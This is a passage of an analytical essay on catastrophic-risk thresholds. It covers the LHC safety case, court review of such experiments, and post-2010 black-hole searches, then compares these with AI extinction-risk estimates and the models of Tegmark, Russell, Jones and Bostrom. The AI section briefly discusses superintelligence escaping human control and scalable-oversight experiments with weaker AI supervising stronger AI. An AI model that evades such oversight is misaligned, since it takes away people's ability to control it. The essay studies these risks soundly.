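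A judge would ask how old the theory is and how quickly it is changing. Johnson's chronology of the safety case shows one argument after another failing. He marks as abandoned both the 1999 assurance that no collider could make black holes and the 2003 evaporation argument, which Unruh and Schützhold questioned a year later. The first was abandoned, but the 2008 report still gave evaporation as a reason to expect no danger and added the white dwarf argument in case evaporation failed. A judge who counted the evaporation argument as abandoned would penalise CERN for strengthening its case.

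A judge could look for mistakes in the work itself by considering how many assumptions it makes and where its data come from. Johnson noticed that Giddings and Mangano cited only a single 2007 paper for five of their eight white dwarfs. The researchers who made those measurements could not have known that anyone would use them to decide whether an experiment might destroy the Earth, and might have taken more care if they had. If that paper were flawed, the argument would rest on the other three stars. This is useful for a non-physicist to find, but the argument does not need all eight stars, and one suitable star with reliable measurements would provide much of the same support.

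Unconscious failings are harder to detect from published papers. Unlike outsiders, a court can order CERN to hand over documents and question its physicists under oath about any doubts they kept to themselves. Johnson gave an example of expectations distorting even calculations. Physicists looking for free quarks found electric charges that matched the theory very well. When they repeated the analysis with a random number added to the data and removed it only at the end, the agreement disappeared.

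Some of Johnson's evidence against CERN is thin. During his talk, Ellis asked anyone who believed in stable black holes to raise a hand, and reminded the audience that he was holding a laser. Johnson took this obvious joke as a sign that dissent was unwelcome.

In *Judicial Review* he also suggested testing for bias by comparing what scientists say about their own experiment with what they say elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall considered the danger from black holes at the LHC negligible and was content to rely on experts, but when writing about the financial crisis, she warned that experts have conflicts of interest and overlook unlikely events. She admitted that she did not quite know how to deal with the limits of relying on experts. The comparison gives a judge a good question to ask, but it does not prove Randall wrong about the LHC, since banks have often failed and the evidence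 from old stars has no counterpart in finance.

All four of Johnson's inquiries concern P(¬A), the chance that the safety argument fails. A judge who found serious faults under every heading would have good reason to give CERN's report little weight, but she still would not know whether the collider was dangerous. That also depends on P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which Johnson offers no way to assess. A harmless experiment with a badly run review would fail his test. That failure could justify a new, more independent review, but it is a poor reason for a permanent ban.

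Johnson thought a disaster very unlikely. He did not claim that the LHC should be stopped, and left that decision to a judge who had heard both sides.

### Agencies that judge their own experiments

Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, examined experiments that the US government runs itself, such as Brookhaven's collider. When American regulators deal with private companies, they often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. The Department of Energy started its own collider although one of the bounds in its safety report allowed a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 of destroying the Earth. The department did not necessarily accept a risk that large, because its figure was an upper limit and the regulators' figure is an estimate, but nobody outside the department had to approve its reasoning. Johnson also found that the laboratory had since upgraded the collider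 and extended its programme without a new safety assessment.

American law leaves this gap for historical reasons. The government is immune from lawsuits unless it consents to them, and the two main statutes that give its consent both date from 1946, before federal agencies ran research of this kind. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people claim money after an injury but not stop an activity beforehand. It also exempts decisions that call for an official's judgement, including the decision that a risk is acceptable. The Administrative Procedure Act deals mainly with how agencies make rules and decide cases. Some of its general clauses could support a challenge to a dangerous experiment, but courts can easily avoid using them.

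Johnson wanted judges to review such experiments without deferring to the agency. He drew on economics and psychology to argue that agencies are likely to misjudge small risks of enormous harm from their own work, and that politicians will not correct them because the dangers sound like science fiction. He thought judges with no special training might have surprising advantages in such cases.

One objection, raised by Gillmor, is that elected bodies should decide how much risk the public will bear. It has some force for the LHC, because the governments of twenty countries had approved the project through CERN's council, and a single judge in Hawaii or Illinois who stopped it would have overruled them all. Johnson answered that if courts always decline such cases, no one can legally challenge what a scientific community agrees about the safety of its own experiments. He expected this to matter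 more in future, and named genetic engineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence as possible sources of similar cases.

Judges also face outside pressure. *Judicial Review* quotes Chief Justice William Rehnquist's remark that they can no more escape the influence of public opinion than anyone else can. Public opinion could help CERN if the press has made the lab's critics look ridiculous, or hurt it if people are frightened.

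A court would also have had to decide how much risk is too much, and no law set a limit. Johnson wrote that if a worldwide authority had set binding safety standards for accelerators and the LHC had violated one, an injunction would have been easy to get. Kent also proposed agreeing on limits in advance. No such authority existed, so a judge would have had to choose the limit and apply it in the same case.

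## What running the collider has and has not shown, 2010–2026

The LHC circulated its first beams in September 2008 and produced its first proton collisions a year later. From 2010 it ran at 7 TeV, then at 8, 13 and 13.6, never reaching the 14 TeV the safety reviewers had assumed. According to CERN's *Final collisions, new horizons*, from June 2026, it delivered 5.4 × 10^16 proton collisions to each of its two main detectors, ATLAS and CMS. This is about half the number Ellis and colleagues had allowed for in 2008. It also delivered some 300 billion heavy-ion collisions.

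The LHC's last physics collisions before its upgrade were on 14 June 2026, and CERN switched the machine off two weeks later. It is due to return in 2030 as the High-Luminosity LHC, with a collision rate up to ten times that of the original design. Even if it produces ten times as many collisions as the 2008 review assumed, cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent on Earth more than 10,000 times over.

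### The search for black holes

Neither CMS nor ATLAS has found any sign of a black hole. CMS reported this at 7 TeV in *Search for microscopic black holes in pp collisions at √s=7 TeV* (2012), at 8 TeV in *Search for microscopic black holes in pp collisions at √s=8 TeV* (2013), and at 13 TeV in *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons* (2026). ATLAS reported the same at the highest energy in *Search for quantum black holes in lepton+jet final states* (2026). One inverse femtobarn (fb⁻¹), the unit used for the amount of data, corresponds to about 10^14 proton collisions.

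| Search | Collision energy | Data | Black hole masses excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS, 2012 | 7 TeV | 4.7 fb⁻¹ | below 3.8 to 5.3 TeV |
| CMS, 2013 | 8 TeV | 12 fb⁻¹ | below 4.3 to 6.2 TeV |
| CMS, 2026 | 13 TeV | 138 fb⁻¹ | below 8.4 to 11.4 TeV |
| ATLAS, 2026 | 13.6 TeV | 164 fb⁻¹ | below 8.6 to 9.4 TeV (7.2 TeV with one warped extra dimension) |

The limits are given as ranges because they depend on the assumed number of extra dimensions and on how the black hole forms and decays. In the models CMS tested at 13 TeV, a black hole evaporates at once into many energetic particles that fly off in all directions. CMS looked for collisions with at least four such particles or jets (narrow sprays of particles) and found no more than ordinary processes would produce. In one example, the limit was about 1.4 TeV higher than in the previous search. About 60% of that gain came from better tables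 of how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum, and only a fifth came from more data.

ATLAS looked for lighter "quantum" black holes, which would break up into two particles before they could evaporate in the usual way. It searched for an electron or a muon on one side and a jet on the other. For combined masses above 5 TeV, it found one event with an electron, where it expected about 1.5 from ordinary processes, and three with muons, where it expected about 3.1. In models that predict these black holes, raising the collision energy from 13 to 13.6 TeV doubles their production at 6 TeV and increases it roughly tenfold at 10.5 TeV.

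All these limits have a confidence level of 95%, which is normal in particle physics but far from a danger threshold of one in a billion. More seriously, the searches assume that the black hole decays visibly. CMS included a model in which evaporation stops and leaves a stable remnant, but the limits there are weaker because less of the energy is visible. A neutral black hole that never radiated, the kind that Giddings and Mangano needed evidence from white dwarfs to rule out, would not produce the shower of particles that CMS was looking for.

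Strictly speaking, failing to find evaporating black holes makes stable ones very slightly more likely. If P(E) is the prior probability that the LHC makes evaporating black holes and P(S) the probability that it makes stable ones, ruling out the first leaves

P(S) / (1 − P(E)).

Given Carroll's guess of a 0.1% chance of black holes of any kind, the increase is at most one part in a thousand. This is negligible, but it shows that these searches are not direct evidence against the dangerous case. They have not confirmed Hawking radiation either, because they have found no black holes.

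Searches that do not depend on evaporation help more. If gravity becomes strong at energies the LHC can reach, some collisions should produce gravitons, the particles thought to carry gravity, which would escape into the extra dimensions and leave a jet with nothing visible to balance it. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, report that such searches had already raised the lower limit on the energy at which gravity becomes strong to above 3.5 TeV. In six dimensions, the shortest time a black hole would need to consume the Earth grows with the square of this energy. Raising the energy from 1 TeV to 3.5 TeV makes that time about twelve times longer, or roughly 600,000 years.

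The same result makes it harder for the LHC to produce such a black hole. Sokolov and Pshirkov require a black hole in six dimensions to have a mass at least five times the energy at which gravity becomes strong, because the usual description is unreliable below that. This sets the minimum at 17.5 TeV, more than the LHC's full energy. Giddings and Mangano used a factor of three, which lowers the minimum to 10.5 TeV, within the LHC's reach. Plaga had warned that even lighter black holes might form.

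None of this bears on strangelets. The case against them relies on the thermal model, which experimenters can test by counting light nuclei such as deuterium and helium. Counts that matched its predictions would support the model, although strangelets would still lie outside the tested range.

### What survival is evidence for

Suppose the LHC had the same chance q of causing an immediate disaster in each of the twelve years that CERN counts as years of operation. The chance of no disaster in all twelve years would be (1 − q)^12.

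| Hypothesis | Chance of no disaster by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Immediate disaster, 50% a year | 1 in 4,096 |
| Immediate disaster, 10% a year | 28% |
| Immediate disaster, 1% a year | 89% |
| Immediate disaster, one in a million a year | 99.999% |
| A trapped black hole that needs 100,000 years to grow | 100% |

Survival is strong evidence against the first hypothesis and weak evidence against the second. At 95% confidence, survival rules out only risks above about 22% a year, and even that limit is calculated without correcting for the observer selection effect.

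Serious critics had never suggested a risk that large. Ord put the overall chance of disaster between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, which gave the Earth at least a 99.99% chance of surviving. CERN's physicists put that chance at practically 100%. The Earth's survival fits both estimates almost equally well, so it cannot show who was right.

How much we can learn from having survived the LHC's runs depends on what a prior of one in a million refers to. Calogero had distinguished ignorance about the laws of nature from chance within a given run. If the prior was the probability of laws under which the LHC was certain to destroy the Earth quickly, survival has ruled those laws out, leaving aside observer selection. But if the laws made a disaster possible but very rare, survival barely changes the estimate. The collider's record is also of little use for judging the safety of its successor.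 A disaster rate low enough that it would probably have caused none so far could cause several in a future run with ten times as many collisions as all past runs combined.

Survival is evidence against a few specific claims. In Plaga's example, a trapped black hole would reach full power within milliseconds, and Rössler spoke of the Earth's destruction within years. If the LHC had produced such trapped black holes early on, people would have noticed by now. Cosmic rays hitting the Earth could not have provided this evidence, because any black holes they made would usually move too fast to be trapped.

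The LHC's operation since 2010 does not test the slow case, in which a black hole would need 100,000 years to consume the Earth. Less than 0.02% of that time has passed, so if the LHC had trapped such a black hole in its first year, the world in 2026 would look exactly as it does. As in 2008, the reasons for thinking it has not are the theory of black hole decay and the survival of old white dwarfs.

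The decision to start the machine should be judged by whether the evidence available in 2008 put the probability of disaster below the danger threshold, not by the good outcome. Brookhaven's collider has done no harm either, but its first safety report measured its margin of error from the wrong baseline. Similarly, the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 cannot justify the decision afterwards, because the expected benefit depended on how likely such a discovery seemed in 2008 and how much it was worth.

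Later work can change how we judge CERN's decision if it reveals something about the quality of the original reasoning. A fatal mistake in the white dwarf argument would make the decision look worse, even though nothing happened. Sokolov and Pshirkov found a minor weakness. Giddings and Mangano had assumed that all the black holes would have the lowest possible mass and the same sideways momentum. Sokolov and Pshirkov calculated that the mass assumption alone would have left out 30% to 50% of the black holes trapped in the Earth. The original argument already allowed for the possibility that the Earth might trap some, so this does not affect its conclusion.

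### A collider at 100 TeV

Sokolov and Pshirkov asked whether the same argument would hold for a machine like the proposed Future Circular Collider, which could ultimately reach 100 TeV. A cosmic-ray proton needs about 5 × 10^18 eV to match that collision energy, some 50 times more than for the LHC. Because the number of cosmic rays falls roughly with the square of their energy, such collisions occur naturally about 2,600 times less often. Any black holes would also be harder to stop, because under the stronger limits on extra dimensions each one would interact less with matter.

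Sokolov and Pshirkov assumed, as Giddings and Mangano had, that Hawking radiation does not exist, although they called evaporation "an inevitable consequence of quantum theory". As in the 2008 analysis, a black hole could consume the Earth within the lifetime of the Solar System only in theories with five or six dimensions. They concentrated on six because, with five, the warping of the extra dimension would have to fall within a narrow range.

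For that case they calculated how many black holes the collider would make over its lifetime, assuming nearly twenty times the data the LHC delivered, and what fraction would be slow enough to stay in the Earth. They compared this with the number that cosmic rays would have left in a white dwarf of 1.2 solar masses over a billion years. To be cautious, they allowed for heavy nuclei among the cosmic rays, using measurements from the Pierre Auger Observatory, a cosmic-ray detector in Argentina.

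If black holes keep their electric charge, white dwarfs stop all of them. The argument fails only if protons make up less than about 1 in 70,000 of the relevant cosmic rays, and observations show that the proportion is higher. Sokolov and Pshirkov concluded that the collider cannot produce stable charged black holes.

Neutral black holes are harder to exclude. If gravity becomes strong below 7.3 TeV, such a white dwarf would have stopped at least one, and that black hole would have destroyed the star in less than 40,000 years. If gravity becomes strong between 7.3 and about 14 TeV, black holes would pass through the star, but the collider could still make them, so the star's survival doesn't rule them out. Better knowledge of cosmic rays would hardly narrow this range, since even if they were all protons, the lower limit would rise only to 7.4 TeV.

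The lower limit is based on an expected total of one black hole, so a star could have escaped by luck, as with the lunar bounds. But requiring an expected total of three would probably change the limit little, because it hardly changes even when the number of black holes rises steeply.

Magnetic fields shield neutron stars from most cosmic rays, so Sokolov and Pshirkov considered black holes that would reach the stars from elsewhere, such as those made when cosmic rays hit the thin gas between galaxies. This gave a limit of only 4.1 to 5.4 TeV, depending on the share of protons among the cosmic rays. They suggested two observations that might close the gap. One is detecting neutrinos above 10^5 TeV, which can reach a neutron star despite its magnetic field. The other is finding old neutron stars near the centre of the Galaxy, where dense gas provides more targets for cosmic rays.

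Their formula gives a growth time of at least 2.7 million years at the lower edge of the gap and about 10 million at the upper edge. The remaining scenario also requires six dimensions and a black hole that loses its charge even though it emits no Hawking radiation. These requirements make it very unlikely, but the evidence from stars, which excluded such a scenario for the LHC, does not exclude it for a 100 TeV machine. Confidence in this one case therefore has to come from theory again.

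### Black holes and the Higgs vacuum

In one respect, the LHC's results weakened the original safety case. The Brookhaven reviewers had seen nothing in the known laws of physics that required a lower-energy vacuum. But the Higgs mass measured at the LHC, together with the mass of the top quark, suggests that the present vacuum is metastable, meaning that a lower-energy state exists and space could eventually fall into it. By the standard calculation, this would take much longer than the present age of the universe.

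Burda, Gregory and Moss then asked whether black holes could speed it up. In *Gravity and the stability of the Higgs vacuum* (2015), they argued that a small black hole could act as a seed for a bubble of the new vacuum, which would then form within millions of Planck times, or around 10^-37 seconds. The rate of decay is proportional to e^(−B), with

B = (A_seed − A_remnant) / 4G.

The two areas are the black hole's surface area before and after the bubble forms, and G is the gravitational constant, in units where the other constants equal one. A small black hole has little area to lose, so B is small and decay is fast. But small black holes also evaporate quickly, so the danger exists only if the bubble forms before the black hole is gone.

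Under ordinary gravity, these black holes would be far too heavy for a particle collision to make. Extra dimensions could make them much lighter, and *Higgs boson cosmology* (2015) acknowledged that this raises "an alarming prospect of triggering vacuum decay at the LHC". The reply is that cosmic rays have collided at higher energies throughout the history of the universe without triggering vacuum decay. This argument does not depend on the speed of the collision products.

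In *Higgs Vacuum Decay from Particle Collisions?*, Cuspinera, Gregory and colleagues (2018) added a reason, specific to colliders, to doubt that the LHC could trigger vacuum decay by making black holes. Their calculation uses the known Higgs physics, which may no longer hold above the energy at which gravity becomes strong. The lower vacuum begins to matter only at about 10^8 GeV or more, so the calculation applies only if gravity becomes strong at a still higher energy. In that case the LHC, which reaches about 10^4 GeV, could not make black holes, though the most energetic cosmic rays might. Using Hut and Rees's estimate of at least 10^5 collisions above 10^11 GeV in our past light cone, they found that some could have produced black holes suitable for seeding vacuum decay.

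Mack and McNees (2018) argued in *Bounds on extra dimensions from micro black holes* that theories in which cosmic rays would make many such black holes must be wrong, because no bubble has reached us. For one extra dimension, their argument excludes theories where gravity becomes strong between about 10^17 and 10^18.8 eV, if the lower vacuum begins to matter at the low end of the possible range. Because of the observer selection effect, the inference is sound only if the theory predicts many more bubbles than the limit from the Earth's late formation allows.

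Theorists disagree about whether black holes speed up vacuum decay. *On catalyzed vacuum decay around a radiating black hole* (2020) accounts for the heat a black hole gives off, which tends to stabilise the vacuum around it, but still concludes that the effect is "inevitable" if the known Higgs physics holds at high energies. *Black holes don't source fast Higgs vacuum decay* (2022) finds the rate of decay negligible. It argues that earlier calculations described a black hole sitting in a bath of heat, not one radiating into empty space, and left out the effect of that heat on the Higgs field.

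The LHC's safety does not depend on who is right about whether black holes trigger vacuum decay, because if they do, cosmic rays have had far more opportunities than the collider to start it. The theorists proposed the mechanism years after CERN's review, but the cosmic-ray argument already covered it, because that argument does not require knowing how a collision might disturb the vacuum.

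## How small AI risk would have to be, 2020–2026

The physicists who defended the LHC argued about risks far below one in a billion. People who build AI have put the chance that it causes a catastrophe at 10% or more, and some researchers have calculated that a risk of that size could be worth taking.

In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom calculated that the risk of particle accelerators causing a catastrophe was at most 10^-12 a year. They now take very different positions on AI. Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the probability of disaster before they go ahead, while Bostrom argues that people alive today may gain from going ahead even if that probability is high.

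### The Compton constant

According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark urged AI companies to copy the safety calculations that preceded the first nuclear test. He wanted them to do this before releasing a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. He calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He told companies that saying they felt good about their systems was not enough, according to PC Gamer. He thought that a method they all agreed on would create political pressure to comply.

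*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, calls the probability that such an AI escapes human control the "Compton constant". The paper gives Arthur Compton's wartime figure as 3 × 10^-5, ten times the three in a million in Pearl Buck's article, and calls the story apocryphal. It also treats the figure as Compton's estimate of the danger, whereas Buck presented it as the highest risk he would accept. A decision requires both an estimate of the risk and a limit on acceptable risk, and the Compton constant is only the estimate.

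The wartime physicists never derived a probability, so they are also a poor model for the calculation Tegmark wants. Engels and colleagues had no physical law to work from. They tested weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones in four simple games, and calculated that supervision would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time at one fixed gap in ability. They hoped that more realistic tests would yield a value for the constant, and did not offer these rates as one.

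They also pointed out that the risk may recur. If each new system brings a probability p of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control after n systems is

(1 − p)^n.

If each AI system independently has probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one falls below one half after seven systems at p = 10%, and after 69 at p = 1%. A limit on the risk from a single system is therefore incomplete without a limit on the number of systems.

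### Russell's ceiling

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, has proposed a numerical limit. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he takes one in ten million a year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, and reasons that the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion, presumably also per year. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

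That ratio implies a present risk of about one in a thousand. Russell may have meant a 10% risk spread over a century, which is about that much per year. A 25% risk that isn't spread over years would exceed his ceiling by a factor of at least 25 million.

His ceiling is strict compared with the odds that AI companies quote, but lenient compared with Kent's limits. With about eight billion people alive, it allows between 8 and 80 expected deaths a year. Russell makes extinction only ten to a hundred times less acceptable than a meltdown, although it would kill vastly more people. Kent's method keeps the expected deaths equal. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, it would give

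10^-7 × 1,000 / (8 × 10^9) ≈ 10^-14 a year.

The starting point is uncertain too. Engels and colleagues cite a US limit of 10^-4 a year for damage to a reactor's core, a thousand times higher than Russell's figure for a meltdown. But the ceiling is far below 1% whichever of these numbers is used.

Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, much as Kent had wanted for physics experiments.

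### The probabilities people state

The article that quotes Russell's ceiling also gives estimates from three heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the probability that AI would cause catastrophic harm to humanity at 25%, Sundar Pichai of Google said 10%, and Elon Musk had said 20% the year before. Engels and colleagues cite Amodei's earlier estimate of 10–20%, from 2023. They also report that two leading AI researchers disagree sharply: Yann LeCun considers the probability negligible, while Geoffrey Hinton expects humans to lose control of a superintelligence by default.

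These figures are personal judgements, not survey results, and they are not all estimates of the same outcome. A catastrophe could leave most people alive, and people could lose control of an AI without everyone dying. None of the figures, as quoted, has a time limit either, so an average of them would mean very little.

Unlike most of the collider figures, the AI figures are estimates of risk, not upper bounds on it. A 10% chance of extinction implies 800 million expected deaths. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares such odds to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison fairly reflects what risks people tolerate in daily life, but people can't avoid the risk of extinction from AI the way a passenger can take another plane.

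CERN's insiders told the public that the collider posed no danger, whereas the people who profit from AI give high odds of disaster. This makes their estimates harder to blame on ignorance or hostility, but the estimates may still be wrong, and warning about a product's power can also be good advertising.

### Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. Gilson (2026) describes Jones's two worst cases. Someone might use AI to make a weapon such as a supervirus, or a superintelligence might wipe out humanity, perhaps without malice.

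Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with an AI that raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g each year and has a probability δ each year of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the extra consumption. In the United States, Jones put a year of life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at $40,000, so v is about 6. If growth is 10% a year and the risk 1%, the cost is 0.06 and the gain is 0.10, so the AI should run. At a risk of 2%, the cost is 0.12 and it should never start. Jones wrote that these two risk figures were "completely made up" to illustrate the trade-off.

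In the 1% case, the AI should stop once v has risen to 10. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and how quickly depends on their risk aversion, which Jones calls γ. It measures how fast extra consumption loses its worth. For γ = 1, known as log utility, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption. Consumption must grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55, before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, and the total risk over that time is

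1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 33%.

For γ = 2, v reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%. This takes only four and a half years, and the total risk is 4%. For γ = 3, the total risk is 2%.

In a second model, all the risk comes when people first use the AI. Jones compared the value of a future without AI, where consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, with that of a future in which AI succeeds. The cut-off is the risk at which taking the gamble is worth as much as going without AI.

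| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For γ above 1, there is an upper limit to how good consumption can make life, so even infinite consumption adds little. Longer life adds much more. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) remarked that people need more years to enjoy what they have, not a fourth flat-screen television. If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy in the model rises from 100 to 200 years, and the cut-off for γ = 2 rises from about 5% to 29%.

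The high cut-offs therefore depend mainly on an assumption about medicine. Jones considered it likely that an AI able to speed up growth that much would also reduce mortality, but he had no measurement of how much. He also treated a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledged that many people see the two differently, which could lower the cut-offs.

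The first paper left out spending on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, started from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's economic output per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of output a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1% a year was justified even without counting future generations.

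Posner's value of $50,000 a life does not apply to a risk of 1%, because he chose it for risks below one in a million. If it did apply, the $100,000 would fall to $500.

Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses and published a table of the best decisions. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, which had picked the best of a group of similar options instead of searching all the options. The corrected code recommended pauses in some cases. The mistake was the kind of calculation error that Ord and colleagues had in mind.

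### Bostrom's surgery

Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports that Russell has compared the race to build AI to Russian roulette. One bullet in six chambers gives a risk of 17%, within the range company heads have stated. But a player who survives gains only the stake. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead compares AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

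His simplest model counts only people who are alive now. Without superintelligence, they have on average 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching a superintelligence with a probability p of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, if p is below 97.1%. If a successful launch adds only 20 years, the limit is 33.3%.

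People who care less about the distant future should accept less risk. Discounting future years by 3% a year makes 40 years of life expectancy worth about 18 years and 1,400 worth about 33. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to about 44%.

Bostrom then allowed for waiting. Suppose that safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. In his model, the best time to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

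(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the present death rate (1/40 a year), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r is the continuous rate at which the risk declines. The table gives this level without discounting, together with waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if the initial risk is 20% | Wait if the initial risk is 50% |
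|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Under the model, accepting a high risk is worthwhile when safety research is slow, because waiting then does little to reduce the risk. Waiting for the risk to fall to one in a billion would be worthwhile only if researchers could halve it about once a second.

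In more detailed versions, Bostrom assumed that safety research would go fastest just after developers had built the advanced system but before they deployed it widely. In these versions, it was often best to pause at that point for a few months to a few years. He summed up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but added that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

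Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for speed abhorrent in the present circumstances, and he is uneasy about politicians using it as a guide. A reader of Häggström objected to the surgery comparison, saying that one should normally postpone an operation until it is safe. Bostrom's model already includes that option, but its patient is dying and cannot wait forever. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because the developers of a superintelligence would have no earlier results to cite, as a surgeon does, and would be deciding for everyone, whereas a patient decides only for himself.

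### Why the answers are percentages

Kent arrived at a threshold of 10^-15 a year and Bostrom at 97%, mainly because the benefits they considered grow differently with population, not because they disagree about how bad extinction is. Both thresholds fit the formula p < B/(B + L), where p is the probability of disaster, B is the benefit lost by stopping and L is the loss from a disaster. L grows with the number of people at risk. For a collider, B hardly grows with that number, since the knowledge was worth perhaps ten lives in total. Jones and Bostrom assume that AI would benefit each person it endangers, so B grows as fast as L and population size cancels out. The threshold then depends only on how much each person could gain relative to what they could lose.

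If each person killed had 40 years left to live, ten deaths would equal a loss of about two seconds of life for each of the 6.5 billion people alive in 2008. In Bostrom's calculation, successful AI gives each person another 1,360 years, and 1,360/(1,360 + 40) is his 97.1%. Kent's limit of 10^-15 corresponds to a loss of about a microsecond per person. He took it from rules that protect the neighbours of a waste site, which are set without regard to how much those neighbours might gain.

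Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes a taxi driver who offers to jump across a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. No sensible passenger would agree. For someone with 40 years to live, saving five minutes is worth a risk of about one in four million. The example shows why advocates of speed need the benefit to be enormous, though it does not settle what risk would be reasonable for several more centuries of life.

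### Present people and future generations

The threshold changes again if L includes people not yet born. Suppose successful AI gives each of the eight billion people alive another 20 years, half as many as they have left now. The total benefit is then equal to four billion lives. The table uses Kent's count of 10^17 lives for future generations.

| Who counts | Loss L (lives) | Benefit B (lives) | Threshold |
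|---|---|---|---|
| Present people only | 8 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^9 | 33% |
| Future generations, but only present people benefit | 10^17 | 4 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^-8 |
| Future generations, and all of them live half as long again | 10^17 | 5 × 10^16 | 33% |

Counting future generations lowers the threshold by a factor of about eight million if they gain nothing from AI, but leaves it at 33% if they gain as much as we do. Jones found the same sensitivity. When he gave the future almost full weight, the acceptable risk fell towards zero if he assumed no medical progress, but rose above 90% if he assumed the death rate was halved, because everyone yet to be born would live longer too.

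However, the last row of the table assumes that stopping now means giving up AI forever. If people could build the same AI more safely in ten years, later generations would still get nearly all of the benefit. The main cost of the delay would be the people who died during it, about 170,000 a day or 620 million in total. Even if AI would have saved every one of them, the delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk of extinction by more than

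620 million / 8 billion ≈ 8 percentage points

for someone who counts only present people, or by more than

620 million / 10^17 ≈ 6 × 10^-9

for someone who counts future generations. A person with this wider concern would accept a ten-year delay for almost any measurable improvement in safety. Bostrom cites his own 2003 paper as showing that, from this wider perspective, even very long delays can be right if they lower the risk of extinction. He left it out of the 2026 paper and said that it would also have to count in a full judgement.

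Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* disputed whether a calculation that leaves out future people should guide society. One reply was that voters and governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, or even to foreigners alive today. That is a fair description of politics, but it does not show that giving these people so little weight is right. Another comment defended the approach more modestly, as one element of a broader moral view, and granted that living people care about things the model leaves out, such as their children's happiness and the survival of the world.

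### Where the comparison with the collider fails

Cosmic rays gave the LHC's reviewers a record of more collisions than the machine would ever produce. Superintelligence has no such natural record, which calls for more caution. The closest substitute is experience with earlier AI systems. If developers had released 1,000 of them without a catastrophe, the risk from the next one would be below about 0.3% at 95% confidence, provided that it was no more dangerous than the others. But developers build new systems to be more capable, so even that weak bound would be doubtful.

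Developers can examine an AI before they release it, whereas nobody could inspect a dangerous black hole without making one. In one of Bostrom's models, a system that would cause a catastrophe with probability r also fails each safety test with probability r. Such tests soon expose a very dangerous system, but he notes that they can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Developers would need about three billion passes in a row to show with 95% confidence that r is below one in a billion. Testing is a reason to worry less about obvious dangers, but it cannot by itself show that the risk is below a ceiling like Russell's.

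The stated probabilities are also much larger for AI. Unlike at the LHC, a mistake in an argument for a 10% risk could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. But disagreement about the risk does not bring the average down to zero. Suppose the risk is practically zero if the optimists are right and 10% if they are wrong. The average falls below Jones's 2% only if one is more than 80% sure that the optimists are right. It falls below one in 100 million only if one sees less than one chance in ten million that they are wrong, and only very strong evidence could justify that much confidence.

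The LHC's harmless record is also little evidence about whether warnings over AI are right. Even at Ord's highest figure for the collider's risk, 1 in 10,000, a harmless outcome was almost certain. The probability Pichai stated for AI was a thousand times higher.

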